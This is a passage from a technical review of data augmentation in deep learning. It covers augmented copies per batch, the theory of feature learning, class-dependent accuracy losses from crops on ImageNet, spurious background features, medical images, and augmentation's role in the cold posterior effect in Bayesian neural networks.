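| Flips and crops, four fixed copies | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Flips and crops, four fixed copies in one batch | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| TrivialAugment, flips and crops, new copies each time | 31.3 | 20.1 |

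The study's other results are evidence against flatness as the main cause of the gain, even though noise and flatness rise together here. Training on four fixed copies of each image, made with flips and crops, led to a slightly sharper minimum than training without augmentation. On the very similar CINIC-10 images, four such copies made 48,000 photographs as useful as 2.94 times as many without augmentation. Flips and crops therefore seem able to provide most of their benefit without increasing flatness.

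The link was also missing in a smaller test on CIFAR-100, where random flips and crops left the noise and flatness of a MobileNet V2 network almost unchanged. TrivialAugment was an exception on CINIC-10, because networks trained with it were flat at every training set size, including sizes where its exchange rate was low. The role of flatness is also disputed in related work. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Huang, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) cites evidence that averaging a network's weights over the end of training helps mainly by reducing variance, not by finding flat minima.

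### Several copies of an image in one batch

A more direct test changes the noise while keeping the augmented risk the same. Including several randomly transformed copies of each photograph in a batch reduces the noise from the transformations without changing the average gradient.

*Augment your batch* (Hoffer, Ben-Nun and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method as a way to use large batches. Using four copies of each image raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.3% to 76.86%, and using eight raised AlexNet's from 58.25% to 62.31%. These runs processed more images in total than ordinary training did. In a CIFAR-10 comparison where both networks saw the same number of altered images, grouping the copies into the same batch still improved accuracy by 0.5 points.

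Hoffer and colleagues also measured how similar the gradients of different images were. After five passes through CIFAR-10, the correlation between the gradients of a photograph and its altered copy was 0.56, compared with 0.42 for two different photographs of the same class. By the end of training, these correlations had fallen to 0.13 and 0.04. A copy is partly redundant, but less so than one might expect. They argued that this redundancy is useful because a large batch of related images keeps more gradient noise than a large batch of unrelated ones.

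Fort, Brock and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Multiple Augmentation Samples Per Image During Training Efficiently Decreases Test Error*, considered that explanation incomplete, because it does not explain why large batches with repeated copies also beat small, noisy batches without them. They retuned the step size and the length of training for each number of copies. On CIFAR-100, with 64 different photographs in every batch, a wide ResNet gave these results:

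| Copies of each photograph in a batch | Best test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No augmentation | 61.4% |
| 1 | 74.1% |
| 16 | 74.3% |

Almost all of the gain came from the change in the average gradient. Removing most of the transformation noise helped slightly. On ImageNet, the best accuracy rose from 77.9% with one copy to 78.4% with eight, and training needed a quarter as many passes.

More copies also helped when the batch size was fixed, which meant each batch contained fewer different photographs. With batches of 1,024 images and the same number of steps, four copies gave 73.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and one copy gave 72.1%. Fort and colleagues conclude that noise from the choice of photographs improves generalisation but noise from the choice of transformations harms it.

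This contradicts the explanation based on gradient noise, with one exception. When training continued far beyond its best length, networks with many copies per batch did worse than networks with one, so transformation noise can limit overfitting then. This may matter for the exchange rates because Geiping and colleagues always trained for 60,000 steps, which meant 1,280 passes over a set of 6,000 photographs and 160 over a set of 48,000. Transformation noise may therefore have contributed to the large gains on their smallest training sets.

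### Augmentation and the step size

*How Data Augmentation affects Optimization for Linear Regression* (Hanin and Sun, 2020) works out exactly how augmentation and gradient noise interact. It treats each augmented step as a noisy step on an average loss, which may change during training if the augmentation becomes stronger or weaker. For pixel noise of variance $\sigma_t^2$ at step $t$, that average loss is the ordinary loss plus weight decay of strength $\sigma_t^2$.

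When a model has more weights than examples, ordinary gradient descent cannot change the weights in directions that the data do not cover, so part of the random starting point remains in the final solution. The penalty removes it. If the step size $\eta_t$ and the noise both shrink to zero, training reaches the smallest weights that fit the data, from any starting point, provided that

$$\sum_t \eta_t\sigma_t^2 = \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_t \eta_t^2\sigma_t^2 < \infty$$

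The first condition ensures the penalty acts long enough to remove the leftover weights. The second keeps the total effect of the random draws finite. For example, both hold if $\eta_t$ shrinks like $t^{-0.6}$ and $\sigma_t^2$ like $t^{-0.2}$. If $\sigma_t^2$ also shrinks like $t^{-0.6}$, the first sum is finite, and the noise fades before the penalty has removed the leftover weights.

In this model, the benefit comes from the average loss, and the randomness does harm that smaller steps have to limit. This agrees with Fort and colleagues, although a result for linear regression does not establish what happens in a deep network. Hanin and Sun recommend choosing the augmentation strength and the step size together.

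### Making rare features easier to learn

Another explanation is that augmentation changes the order in which a network learns features. In *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) give the example of a training set in which most cows face right. A network may learn to recognise right-facing cows and memorise the few left-facing ones from incidental details in their pictures. Random flips make both directions equally common, so the network is more likely to learn both.

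They prove a version of this for a two-layer convolutional network. Each image contains one useful feature, such as a cow facing a particular way, and one patch of strong random noise that identifies the individual image. Let $\rho$ be the share of images with a given feature, $n$ the number of images and $s$ a measure of the noise strength. Ignoring constants, the two learning times are

$$t_{\text{learn}} \approx \frac{1}{\rho}, \qquad t_{\text{memorise}} \approx \frac{n}{s}$$

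Suppose there are 1,000 images, $s = 10$, and five of the cows face left. Learning the left-facing feature takes 200 units of time, but memorising the five images takes only 100. Once the network has memorised them, their loss is small and they contribute little to the gradient, so the network does not learn the feature. Adding a flipped copy of every image raises the feature's share to one half and doubles the number of images. Learning the feature now takes 2 units and memorising takes 200.

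Without augmentation, the network fits every training image but misclassifies nearly half of the new images with rare features, while with augmentation its error is close to zero. The proof assumes that the augmentation balances all the features perfectly, and it applies to the point in training when the network first fits the training set. Shen and colleagues do not rule out that the network could also learn the rare features without augmentation if it trained for longer.

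Their experiments suggest that the effect is broader. They added a row of random pixel values to some CIFAR-10 training pictures of cats and dogs, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. The test pictures had no such row, so a network that relied on it did badly. Moving only this row up or down by up to two pixels on every pass improved test accuracy, even though its position still indicated the class. The rest of each picture stayed the same, so the movement could not have taught the network anything new about how cats and dogs vary and only made the misleading feature harder to learn.

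In another experiment, Shen and colleagues trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs plus one fixed altered copy of each. The accuracy was nearly as high as with 50,000 different photographs. This matches the value of 1.93 for two flipped and cropped copies in the exchange-rate study. Shen and colleagues doubt that one copy per photograph could teach a network invariance, and suggest that a cat's ear in a slightly new position is almost as useful as a new ear. The experiment supports their explanation but doesn't rule out learned invariance, because it did not measure invariance.

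Extra real data can be worth less than an augmented copy if it only repeats what is already common. In an artificial task, adding real examples that all had the useful feature in the same position either left test accuracy unchanged or lowered it at moderate noise levels.

### Scarce and repeated data in 2025 and 2026

Developers of language models have recently taken up the same question, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much a repeated or paraphrased token (a word or piece of a word) is worth compared with a new one. If the extra text is $r$ times as long as the original, the average worth of an extra token is

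$$u(r) = \frac{R}{r}\left(1 - e^{-r/R}\right)$$

The constant $R$ limits how much new text the extra text can replace, as a multiple of the original text's length. With $R = 2$, extra text as long as the original replaces new text 0.79 times as long as the original, and ten times as much extra text replaces only 1.99 times the original length. The value of flipped photographs levelled off in a similar way.

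In models with 14 million to 600 million weights, the ceiling fell as models grew, and it fell faster for paraphrases than for plain repetition. Qin and colleagues extrapolate that paraphrasing would not help models with 7 billion weights or more. ResNet-18 showed the opposite trend, with wider versions gaining more from augmentation, so the effect of model size does not carry over from images to text.

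Other studies of repeated text disagree about how the amount of original text affects the value of repetition. Qin and colleagues find that an extra token is worth less when a model already has plenty of text for its size. But *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports a steeper penalty for repetition when the original text is short, and *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression.

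Random changes to training text can delay overfitting. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) describes models trained for 32 passes on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Replacing random tokens reduced the smaller model's final loss from 7.80 to 6.42, but it reduced the lowest loss during training only from 4.97 to 4.84, so stopping early would have provided most of the benefit. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that altered text helps only if it stays close to the task of predicting the next token.

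The clearest case of augmentation replacing new data comes from chemistry. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) trained networks to predict the forces between atoms, using 100 passes over 1% of a dataset. Without augmentation, the loss eventually stopped following the power law seen with fresh data. Augmentation restored that law, though networks with the symmetry built in stayed ahead by a growing margin.

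In robotics, augmented data can help more than real data when conditions change, as with the corrupted photographs. *Augmentron* (2026) replaced half of a robot's real training data with altered versions. In 150 trials per condition, the success rate rose from 66.7% to 76.7% in familiar scenes and from 18.0% to 45.3% among distracting objects.

But adding more copies does not always help. On one bowl-stacking task, *RoboAug* (2026) found that results were best with about five altered examples per real one and declined rapidly beyond fifteen. *Does Feasibility Matter?* (2025) added up to five edited pictures per real photograph of an aircraft. New backgrounds helped across that whole range, while changes of colour and texture helped only in small numbers.

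Developers still use flips on datasets far larger than 350,000 images, the limit for flips estimated from the CINIC-10 curves. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes vision models trained on 15 billion samples with horizontal flips, brightness and saturation changes, and blur that imitates poor-quality uploads. The CINIC-10 limit may not apply to such a collection, since it was estimated on tiny pictures in ten classes, but the continued use of flips does not show how much they add.

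## When the assumption is false for some classes

An exchange rate is calculated from accuracy averaged over all classes, so an augmentation with a high exchange rate can still make some classes harder to recognise. Training programs normally apply the same ranges of crops, flips and colour changes to every photograph, whatever its label. A crop that keeps 8% of the picture may be enough to identify a zebra but not a particular species of spider.

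### Classes that lose accuracy

In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with random resized crops. They varied only the minimum share of the image a crop could cover, from 100% down to the usual 8%, and averaged 20 runs. At 8%, average accuracy was 77.14%, close to the best of 77.29% at 10%. But introducing these crops cut accuracy from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown".

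The harm carried over to another task. Balestriero and colleagues froze the networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a new linear classifier to iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs with 10,000 classes. Accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30% when the ImageNet training had used random crops. With so many classes to choose from, one example can show that a large loss is possible but can't establish the typical loss.

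Crops did not raise accuracy for 4.5% of ImageNet classes, according to a statistical test at 95% confidence. Bouchacourt and colleagues found a higher figure, 12.3%, in 2021 by comparing accuracies directly, which is a less strict method.

Balestriero and colleagues cropped photographs to test how much of the picture six kinds of pretrained network needed to recognise each class. Averaged over classes, accuracy began to fall when a crop kept less than about 30% of the picture. Some classes remained recognisable at 8%, while others became harder to recognise at around 50%. Using the same crop range for every class can therefore turn a balanced training set into one with many informative examples of some classes and few of others. However, whether a network can recognise a crop is only a rough guide to whether the label is still correct.

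### Weight decay also hurts particular classes

Weight decay also affected classes unevenly, even though it assumes nothing about images. The same test indicated that weight decay failed to help 30.3% of classes in a ResNet-50. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer CNN, the share was 78.8%, compared with 0.1% for crops. These figures include classes that gained nothing, so they would be high for any regulariser with little average benefit. But Balestriero and colleagues also found classes whose accuracy clearly fell as weight decay increased, and dropout had similar effects.

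Wrong labels on cropped pictures therefore cannot be the only cause. Every regulariser adds some bias to reduce variance, and the best balance between the two differs between classes. Developers usually choose one strength for all classes based on average accuracy. Replacing augmentation with a general-purpose penalty would not remove this problem.

### How much of the loss comes from ambiguous labels

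Kirichenko and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the apparent harm comes from ImageNet's labels. Each photograph has one official label, but many show objects from several classes, and some classes mean almost the same thing. They rescored the networks with annotations from 2020, when people reviewed candidate labels for the photographs and could accept more than one. An answer counted as correct if it matched any accepted label.

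They measured each class's drop in accuracy as its best accuracy at any of ten crop strengths minus its accuracy with the strongest crops. Accuracy fell by more than 4 points for 83 classes with the original labels but for only 37 with the new annotations, where no class fell by more than 11. The 50 classes with the largest drops on the original labels fell about 5 points on average by those labels but only 1 by the new ones.

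The best-known loss, on "barn spider", largely disappeared under the new labels. Accuracy fell from 63% to 47% by the original labels, but by the new ones it was highest with the strongest crops. Even the count of 37 may be slightly too high, because a comparison with the best of ten settings can never show a gain, so random variation always adds to the measured loss.

Kirichenko and colleagues then examined which classes the networks confused more often as crops became stronger. They left out animals, whose labels are especially unreliable, and roughly sorted the remaining confusions by meaning and by how often two labels applied to the same photograph.

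| Relation between the classes | Share of confusions | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar objects | 53% | frying pan and wok |
| Objects that often appear together | 21% | academic gown and mortarboard |
| Nearly the same meaning | 16% | sunglass and sunglasses |
| Unrelated objects | 10% | bath towel and pillow |

Answering "sunglasses" for an image labelled "sunglass" is hardly a mistake, but most of the other confusions are more clearly errors. For example, a crop from a photograph labelled "academic gown" may contain only the mortarboard, so the network learns to answer "academic gown" for a mortarboard on its own.

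### Why the remedy for wheels is to change the crops of cars

Cropping images of one class can reduce accuracy on another, as when a tight crop of a car looks like a wheel. Suppose that, in one pass through the data, 300 crops labelled "wheel" and 500 labelled "car" all show a wheel with a little bodywork around it. The network cannot tell the two groups apart, so its loss on them is smallest when it gives "car" a probability of 500/800, or 62.5%. It then predicts "car" for such an image even when the correct label is "wheel".

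The table extends this invented example to two possible remedies.

| Crops used in training | Close-ups labelled "wheel" | Close-ups labelled "car" | Best probability for "wheel" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tight for both classes | 300 | 500 | 37.5% |
| Tight for cars, none for wheels | 100 | 500 | 16.7% |
| Mild for cars, tight for wheels | 300 | 100 | 75% |

Balestriero and colleagues had tried the approach in the second row. They cropped every class except those that cropping hurt, but those classes still lost accuracy. They concluded that cropping most of the data affects the whole network, including how it handles classes that are never cropped. Kirichenko and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, which is that this remedy stops the cropping of wheel pictures, but the misleading pictures are crops of cars.

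Their own method has four steps:

1. Train networks with different crop strengths and count how often each class is a wrong answer. These errors are the class's false positives.
2. Select the 10 to 50 classes whose false positives increase most with stronger crops. In the example, "car" would be one of them.
3. For each selected class, choose the crop strength that gives the fewest false positives and missed examples combined.
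4. Train a new network with these settings, keeping the 8% lower bound for all other classes.

They compared the policies on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. The "harmed classes" are the 50 that lose most from strong crops.

| Crop policy | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower bound of 8% for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Lower bound of 60% for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
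| No random crops for harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Adjusted crops for 50 classes with many false positives | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The adjusted crops raised accuracy on the harmed classes by 2.4 points (Kirichenko and colleagues report this as 2.5%) and lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 points. That is nearly half of what the harmed classes would gain if every class had mild crops. In a small vision transformer, adjusting the crops for only ten classes raised accuracy on the harmed classes from 52.3% to 55.5%.

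The gains may be somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the crop strengths using the same validation photographs on which they measured accuracy. The method also requires training several networks first. As a check that requires less training, they recommend training one additional network with milder augmentation and comparing the two networks' false positives and missed examples for each class.

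Augmentations other than crops can also cause such confusions. In the same study, colour jitter and RandAugment often affected pairs of classes that differ in colour or texture. On CIFAR-100, mixup could increase confusion between classes from the same broad category.

### Differences between classes without augmentation

Classes differ in accuracy even without augmentation, and augmentation can reduce the overall difference while lowering accuracy on a few classes. Jiang, Ban and Weng (*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, 2024) trained ResNet-50 networks on several datasets with and without random crops. Crops narrowed the range of class accuracies by 3.0 points on ImageNet. They widened it by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 points on CIFAR-100, but these changes were no larger than the reported variation. Cui and colleagues (*Classes Are Not Equal*,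 2024) likewise concluded that augmentation makes accuracy somewhat more even across classes.

Jiang and colleagues also proposed giving more weight in the loss to classes with low training accuracy. On ImageNet, this raised average accuracy on the worst tenth of classes from 35.9% to 36.7%, a gain well within the variation between settings.

The dataset and architecture matter too. Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, repeated the crop experiment on FashionMNIST with a ResNet-50. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when crops removed 10% of the image's height and width, and was near zero when they removed 43%. Accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when crops removed 36%. Each network trained on crops of one fixed size and then classified whole images, so part of the drop for coats may come from the difference in scale.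 A Swin Transformer responded differently from the CNNs, and Angelakis and Rass describe vision transformers as more robust in some cases.

Large differences between classes remain in recent work. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, report class accuracies from 16% to 100% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Classes with low accuracy tend to have more varied features inside the network. Zhu and colleagues therefore change the loss for an image of class $y$ to

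$$\ell = -\ln\big[\operatorname{softmax}(z/\gamma_y)\big]_y$$

where $z$ is the list of class scores, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and $\gamma_y$ is larger for classes with larger or more varied features. Dividing by a larger number brings the scores closer together, so the network has to separate the correct class by a wider margin to reach the same loss. A second term keeps features of the same class close together. Across seven datasets, the method improved accuracy on difficult classes without reducing it on easy ones. It leaves the augmented images unchanged, so crops of cars that look like wheels remain in the training data.

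### Misleading backgrounds

A spurious feature helps predict the label in the training data but isn't part of the object, such as the web in a picture of a spider. In *ModelDiff*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) studied such features in ResNet-18 networks trained on 17 groups of animals from ImageNet. They compared networks trained with and without flips and crops, which raised average accuracy from 81% to 89%. They estimated which training images influenced each prediction, then looked for groups of test images on which the two kinds of network relied on different training images. One group consisted of spiders on webs, and another of salamanders with yellow dots.

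The researchers tested whether these features mattered by adding them to other pictures. A faint web raised the predicted probability of "spider" by 11 percentage points in networks trained with augmentation and by 1 point in networks trained without it. Yellow dots raised the probability of "salamander" by 14 points with augmentation and 2 points without. The web probably had this effect because a crop can miss the spider but include part of the web, and the crop is still labeled "spider".

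Augmentation can also make networks rely less on a spurious feature. Shen and colleagues found that moving a misleading row of pixels did this. The effect of augmentation depends on whether the transformation disrupts the object or the spurious feature more.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) measured accuracy on the worst-performing group of images after retraining only the network's last layer. Mixup reduced this accuracy from 42% to 30% on satellite images, perhaps because blending makes such detailed images too hard to learn from, but it improved accuracy on photographs of birds and faces. Randomly erasing patches reduced accuracy on the bird photographs. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a patch is more likely to hide the whole bird than the whole background, which encourages the network to use the background.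 Their direct evidence for this is weak, because the background could be recovered from the network's features with 91.8% accuracy after training with erasing and 91.4% without augmentation, a difference within the measurement uncertainty.

*Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) reports a related test that placed ImageNet objects on different backgrounds. The table compares two pretrained ResNet-50 networks on objects that fill about 14% of the image.

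| Test pictures | Basic recipe | Recipe with more augmentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 76.1% | 80.3% |
| Object in the centre, original background | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| Object in a corner, original background | 52.5% | 58.5% |
| Object in the centre, random background | 28.4% | 33.3% |
| Object in a corner, random background | 27.4% | 20.0% |

The network trained with more augmentation did better except when the object was in a corner against an unrelated background, where it did worse. The two networks may differ in other parts of their training, so the comparison does not prove that augmentation caused the drop. Varying the backgrounds is a more direct way to address misleading ones. *ForAug* (2025) combines objects with new backgrounds during training, and it improved ImageNet accuracy most consistently when the other augmentation was weak or moderate.

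### Subgroups within a class

Augmentation can also affect different kinds of picture within one class. In *ImageNet-X*, Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) labelled ImageNet photographs by how they differ from typical examples of their class, such as in pose, colour or background. For each difference, they divided a network's error rate on the affected photographs by its overall error rate.

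Stronger crops lowered this ratio for unusual poses and partly visible objects, but raised it for small objects and unusual backgrounds. Colour jitter lowered it for unusual colours and dark objects, but raised it for unusual poses, as did blur. The ratio can rise even when a model makes fewer mistakes. If the overall error falls from 20% to 16% and the error on small objects falls from 30% to 28%, the ratio for small objects rises from 1.5 to 1.75.

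General-purpose augmentation may barely change the accuracy gap between demographic groups. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared training methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The gap was 6.76 points with ordinary training, 6.80 with RandAugment and 6.90 with mixup.

### Medical and scientific images

Transformations designed for everyday photographs can be unsuitable for medical images. *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Ultrasound Images* (2025) tested augmentations separately and classed each as effective, ineffective or harmful. TrivialAugment worked best when it drew only from the effective ones, and its results got worse as the others were added.

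*Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?* (2026) reports a larger drop in accuracy on chest X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19. The researchers made 2,400 altered images from 600 originals. Training accuracy barely changed, but test accuracy fell by an average of 24.75% across several networks. With so few originals, overfitting to repeated versions of the same X-rays may explain the drop just as well as wrong labels would.

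Test-time averaging can fail on medical images too. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) averaged predictions over 50 transformed copies of each image, which reduced accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of network and dataset. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 55.4% on microscope images of tissue but rose from 74.2% to 75.8% on images of skin conditions. The guarantee that averaging does no harm requires exact invariance, which these transformations evidently lacked. A network can fail on a copy just because it looks unfamiliar, so the drop in accuracy does not show that the transformations changed the correct diagnosis.

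Average results can hide differences between classes in these tests as well. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) transformed CIFAR-10 pictures and counted failures in systems that search for similar images. With the Titan image model, shifting the pictures reduced the average number of failures from 573 to 537. But the standard deviation between classes rose from 243 to 335, so the effect of the shift varied considerably between classes.

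## Augmentation as a Bayesian prior, and learning it from data

Developers usually choose the ranges of crops and rotations by trial and error. Bayesian methods can choose them from the training data alone if the augmentation can be written as a prior. Strictly, a prior is a probability distribution over models that does not depend on the training labels. Ordinary augmentation is not a prior in this sense, because it changes the data and leaves the distribution over models unchanged.

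### Bayes' rule for a network

Ordinary training returns one setting of the weights. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over all settings, which follows from Bayes' rule:

$$p(w\,|\,D) = \frac{p(D\,|\,w)\;p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The prior $p(w)$ is the probability of the weights $w$ before observing the training set $D$. The likelihood $p(D\,|\,w)$ is the product, over all training images, of the probability that a network with these weights gives to the image's label. The posterior $p(w\,|\,D)$ is the prior times the likelihood, normalized to total 1. To classify a new image, the Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability.

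The negative log-likelihood is the usual cross-entropy loss, and the negative log of a Gaussian prior is weight decay plus a constant. Ordinary training with weight decay therefore looks for the single most probable setting of the weights.

Nobody can compute the full average exactly for a network with many weights. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) approximated it with a sampling method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on 512 processors. The CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training set. Other researchers use approximations that need less computation.

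### Altered copies are not new observations

The simplest way to include augmentation is to count $K$ altered copies of a photograph as $K$ observations. Suppose one setting of the weights gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6. A single photograph then favours the first setting by 1.5 to 1. Ten copies counted separately favour it by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, even if the copies are identical and add no information.

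Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, argue that multiplying the probabilities is a mistake because it treats the copies' labels as independent, as if a different person had labelled each copy. The program actually reused the label that one person gave the original. The number of copies is also arbitrary. An image has infinitely many rotations even within a narrow range, and counting them all would make the prior irrelevant.

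Standard augmented training avoids this overcounting because it averages over the copies instead of adding them up. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, worked out which posterior results:

1. Each step draws one of the $K$ copies of an image at random and uses the gradient of $\log p(y_i\,|\,T_jx_i, w)$.
2. Averaged over the draws, this gradient is $1/K$ times the sum over all the copies.
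3. Since $\frac1K\log p = \log p^{1/K}$, the sampler settles on

$$p_{\text{aug}}(w\,|\,D) \propto p(w)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{K} p(y_i\,|\,T_jx_i, w)^{1/K}$$

The exponents make each photograph count as one observation in total, but the result is no longer a proper likelihood, because the values for the possible labels generally don't add up to 1, as probabilities must. The table gives an example in which a network is fairly sure about a photograph of a cat and undecided about its mirror image.

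| | Cat | Dog | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original photograph | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Mirror image | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Averaged log-likelihoods | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Averaged probabilities | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The third row adds up to 1 only if the network gives both versions the same probabilities. Otherwise the total is less than 1 by an amount that depends on the image and the weights, so dividing by a constant won't make it add up to 1 in general.

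Augmentation also differs from a prior in that its influence does not weaken as data accumulate. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) points out that the log-prior is counted only once, while every example adds a term to the log-likelihood, so the prior's influence shrinks like $1/n$. With augmentation, every new photograph brings its own altered copies, so the pressure towards invariance stays as strong as before. This is why the false symmetry in the two-pixel example still did damage at 5,000 images.

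### Putting the invariance into the prior

van der Wilk, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood*, proposed a construction that leaves the data alone. They start from an unrestricted random function $g$ and average it over the transformations:

$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}_T\big[g(Tx)\big]$$

Any prior over $g$ then gives a prior over $f$. As with feature averaging, every $f$ is exactly invariant if the transformations cover a whole group evenly. The likelihood uses only the $n$ original labels, so nothing is counted twice.

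With a narrower range of transformations, $f$ can still change slowly as the image changes. Averaging over rotations of up to 15 degrees makes $f$ nearly the same for a 6 and a slightly tilted 6, because the two averages share most of their terms. The averages for a 6 and a 9 share no terms, so $f$ can differ between them. van der Wilk and colleagues call this weaker property insensitivity and consider it more useful than strict invariance for most tasks.

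They applied the idea to Gaussian processes, which are kernel-based probability distributions over functions. Averaging $g$ over transformations turns its kernel into the averaged kernel that Dao and colleagues derived the same year from augmented training.

For a network that classifies images, Nabarro and colleagues compare averaging the class probabilities across augmented copies of an image with averaging the scores that the network converts into probabilities. If one copy has the scores 10 and −10 and another has −1 and 1, the average scores are 4.5 and −4.5, which makes the first class almost certain. Averaging the probabilities gives the first class only about 0.56. Averaging probabilities therefore penalises a network when its predictions for the copies disagree, while averaging scores lets one confident prediction outweigh the other.

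Both versions are proper likelihoods. They require more computation than ordinary augmentation because one random copy is no longer enough to estimate the loss without bias. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the estimate improved noticeably from one copy to two and hardly at all beyond eight.

### The dispute over cold posteriors

If the prior and the likelihood describe the data correctly, the Bayesian average should give the best possible predictions. Wenzel and colleagues tested this by raising the posterior to a power:

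$$p_T(w\,|\,D) \propto \big(p(D\,|\,w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

The number $T$ is called the temperature. At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary posterior. Below 1 it is "cold", or more concentrated on the best-fitting weights, as if every photograph had occurred $1/T$ times. On CIFAR-10, with random flips and crops, a 20-layer ResNet predicted much better at temperatures between 0.0001 and 0.1 than at 1, where it did worse than a single network with ordinary training. A network that classified film reviews also predicted best at temperatures below 1, between about 0.01 and 0.2.

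Wenzel and colleagues checked whether inaccurate sampling, gradient noise or the scale of the prior explained the result, and none did. They also considered augmentation as a possible cause, because training with it does not correspond to a proper likelihood. They called their test of this on a modified ResNet "slightly inconclusive", though the effect seemed to remain.

Izmailov and colleagues read the same evidence differently, concluding that the cold posterior effect is "largely an artifact of data augmentation". They noted that the earlier results at $T = 1$ were already close to the best once augmentation was off and one type of layer had been replaced. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. Their own sampling, which was much more accurate and also used no augmentation, gave higher accuracy at $T = 1$ than an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks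 on both CIFAR-10 and the film reviews, though cooling still helped on corrupted images.

This explanation does not easily account for the film review results, where Wenzel and colleagues found the effect without any augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues used better sampling and did not find it, so the two groups disagree about whether the effect occurs there as well as about its cause.

Kapoor and colleagues explain how augmentation could produce the effect. The exponents of $1/K$ make the posterior warmer, as if each copy counted for only a fraction of an observation. A temperature of $1/K$ cancels them. Whether it should cancel them depends on the copies:

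- If all the copies are identical, together they are worth one observation, and the exponent of $1/K$ is exactly right.
- If the network's predictions on the copies are unrelated, each copy tests something different, and $T = 1/K$ is right.

Real augmented copies lie between these two cases, and more varied copies should need more cooling. This held for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the best temperature, judged by the probability the network gave to the test labels, was lower when the copies were more varied.

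| Augmentation | Approximate number of copies | Best temperature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizontal or vertical flips | 2 | 1 |
| Crops, with or without flips | 100 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| AugMix, which blends chains of random changes | very many | 0.0001 or less |

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is that the model assumes too many labels are wrong. Suppose that, before training, every possible list of 100 class probabilities is equally likely. After one observed label, the expected probability of that class is only 2/101, about 2%. Almost no CIFAR photographs are mislabelled, so the network should be far more confident. At $T = 0.01$ the label counts as 100 observations, and the expected probability rises to 50.5%. Kapoor and colleagues got the same benefit without cooling by adding a prior that favours confident predictions on the training photographs, regardless of the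 class predicted. With this prior, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to its best at $T = 1$ and barely changed with temperature.

Nabarro and colleagues had meanwhile tested whether the improper likelihood caused the cold posterior effect. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with the proper likelihoods, averaging over eight copies. The effect persisted in every version except one, which averaged the scores over a fixed set of copies and was by far the least accurate. Contrary to Izmailov and colleagues, they concluded that the model with augmentation is closer to the truth, since augmentation clearly improves predictions, and that the effect's absence without augmentation is the artifact.

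Kapoor and colleagues reply that a likelihood can be proper and still describe the data badly. Nobody labelled the training photographs by considering all their crops. They also regard the need for cooling as a sign that the model is wrong. This reply is persuasive, but accepting it means giving up the simpler claim that improper likelihoods cause the effect.

Augmentation is enough to produce cold posteriors and probably causes most of the reported cases in image classification, but later work shows that it is not the only cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduces the effect with augmentation alone, with the prior alone, and with only the removal of ambiguous images when a dataset is put together. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) models the correlations between augmented copies and proves that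 cooling then approximates the correct posterior, and matches it in simplified settings. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) finds that augmentation strengthens the effect when the copies carry extra information about how the data arise.

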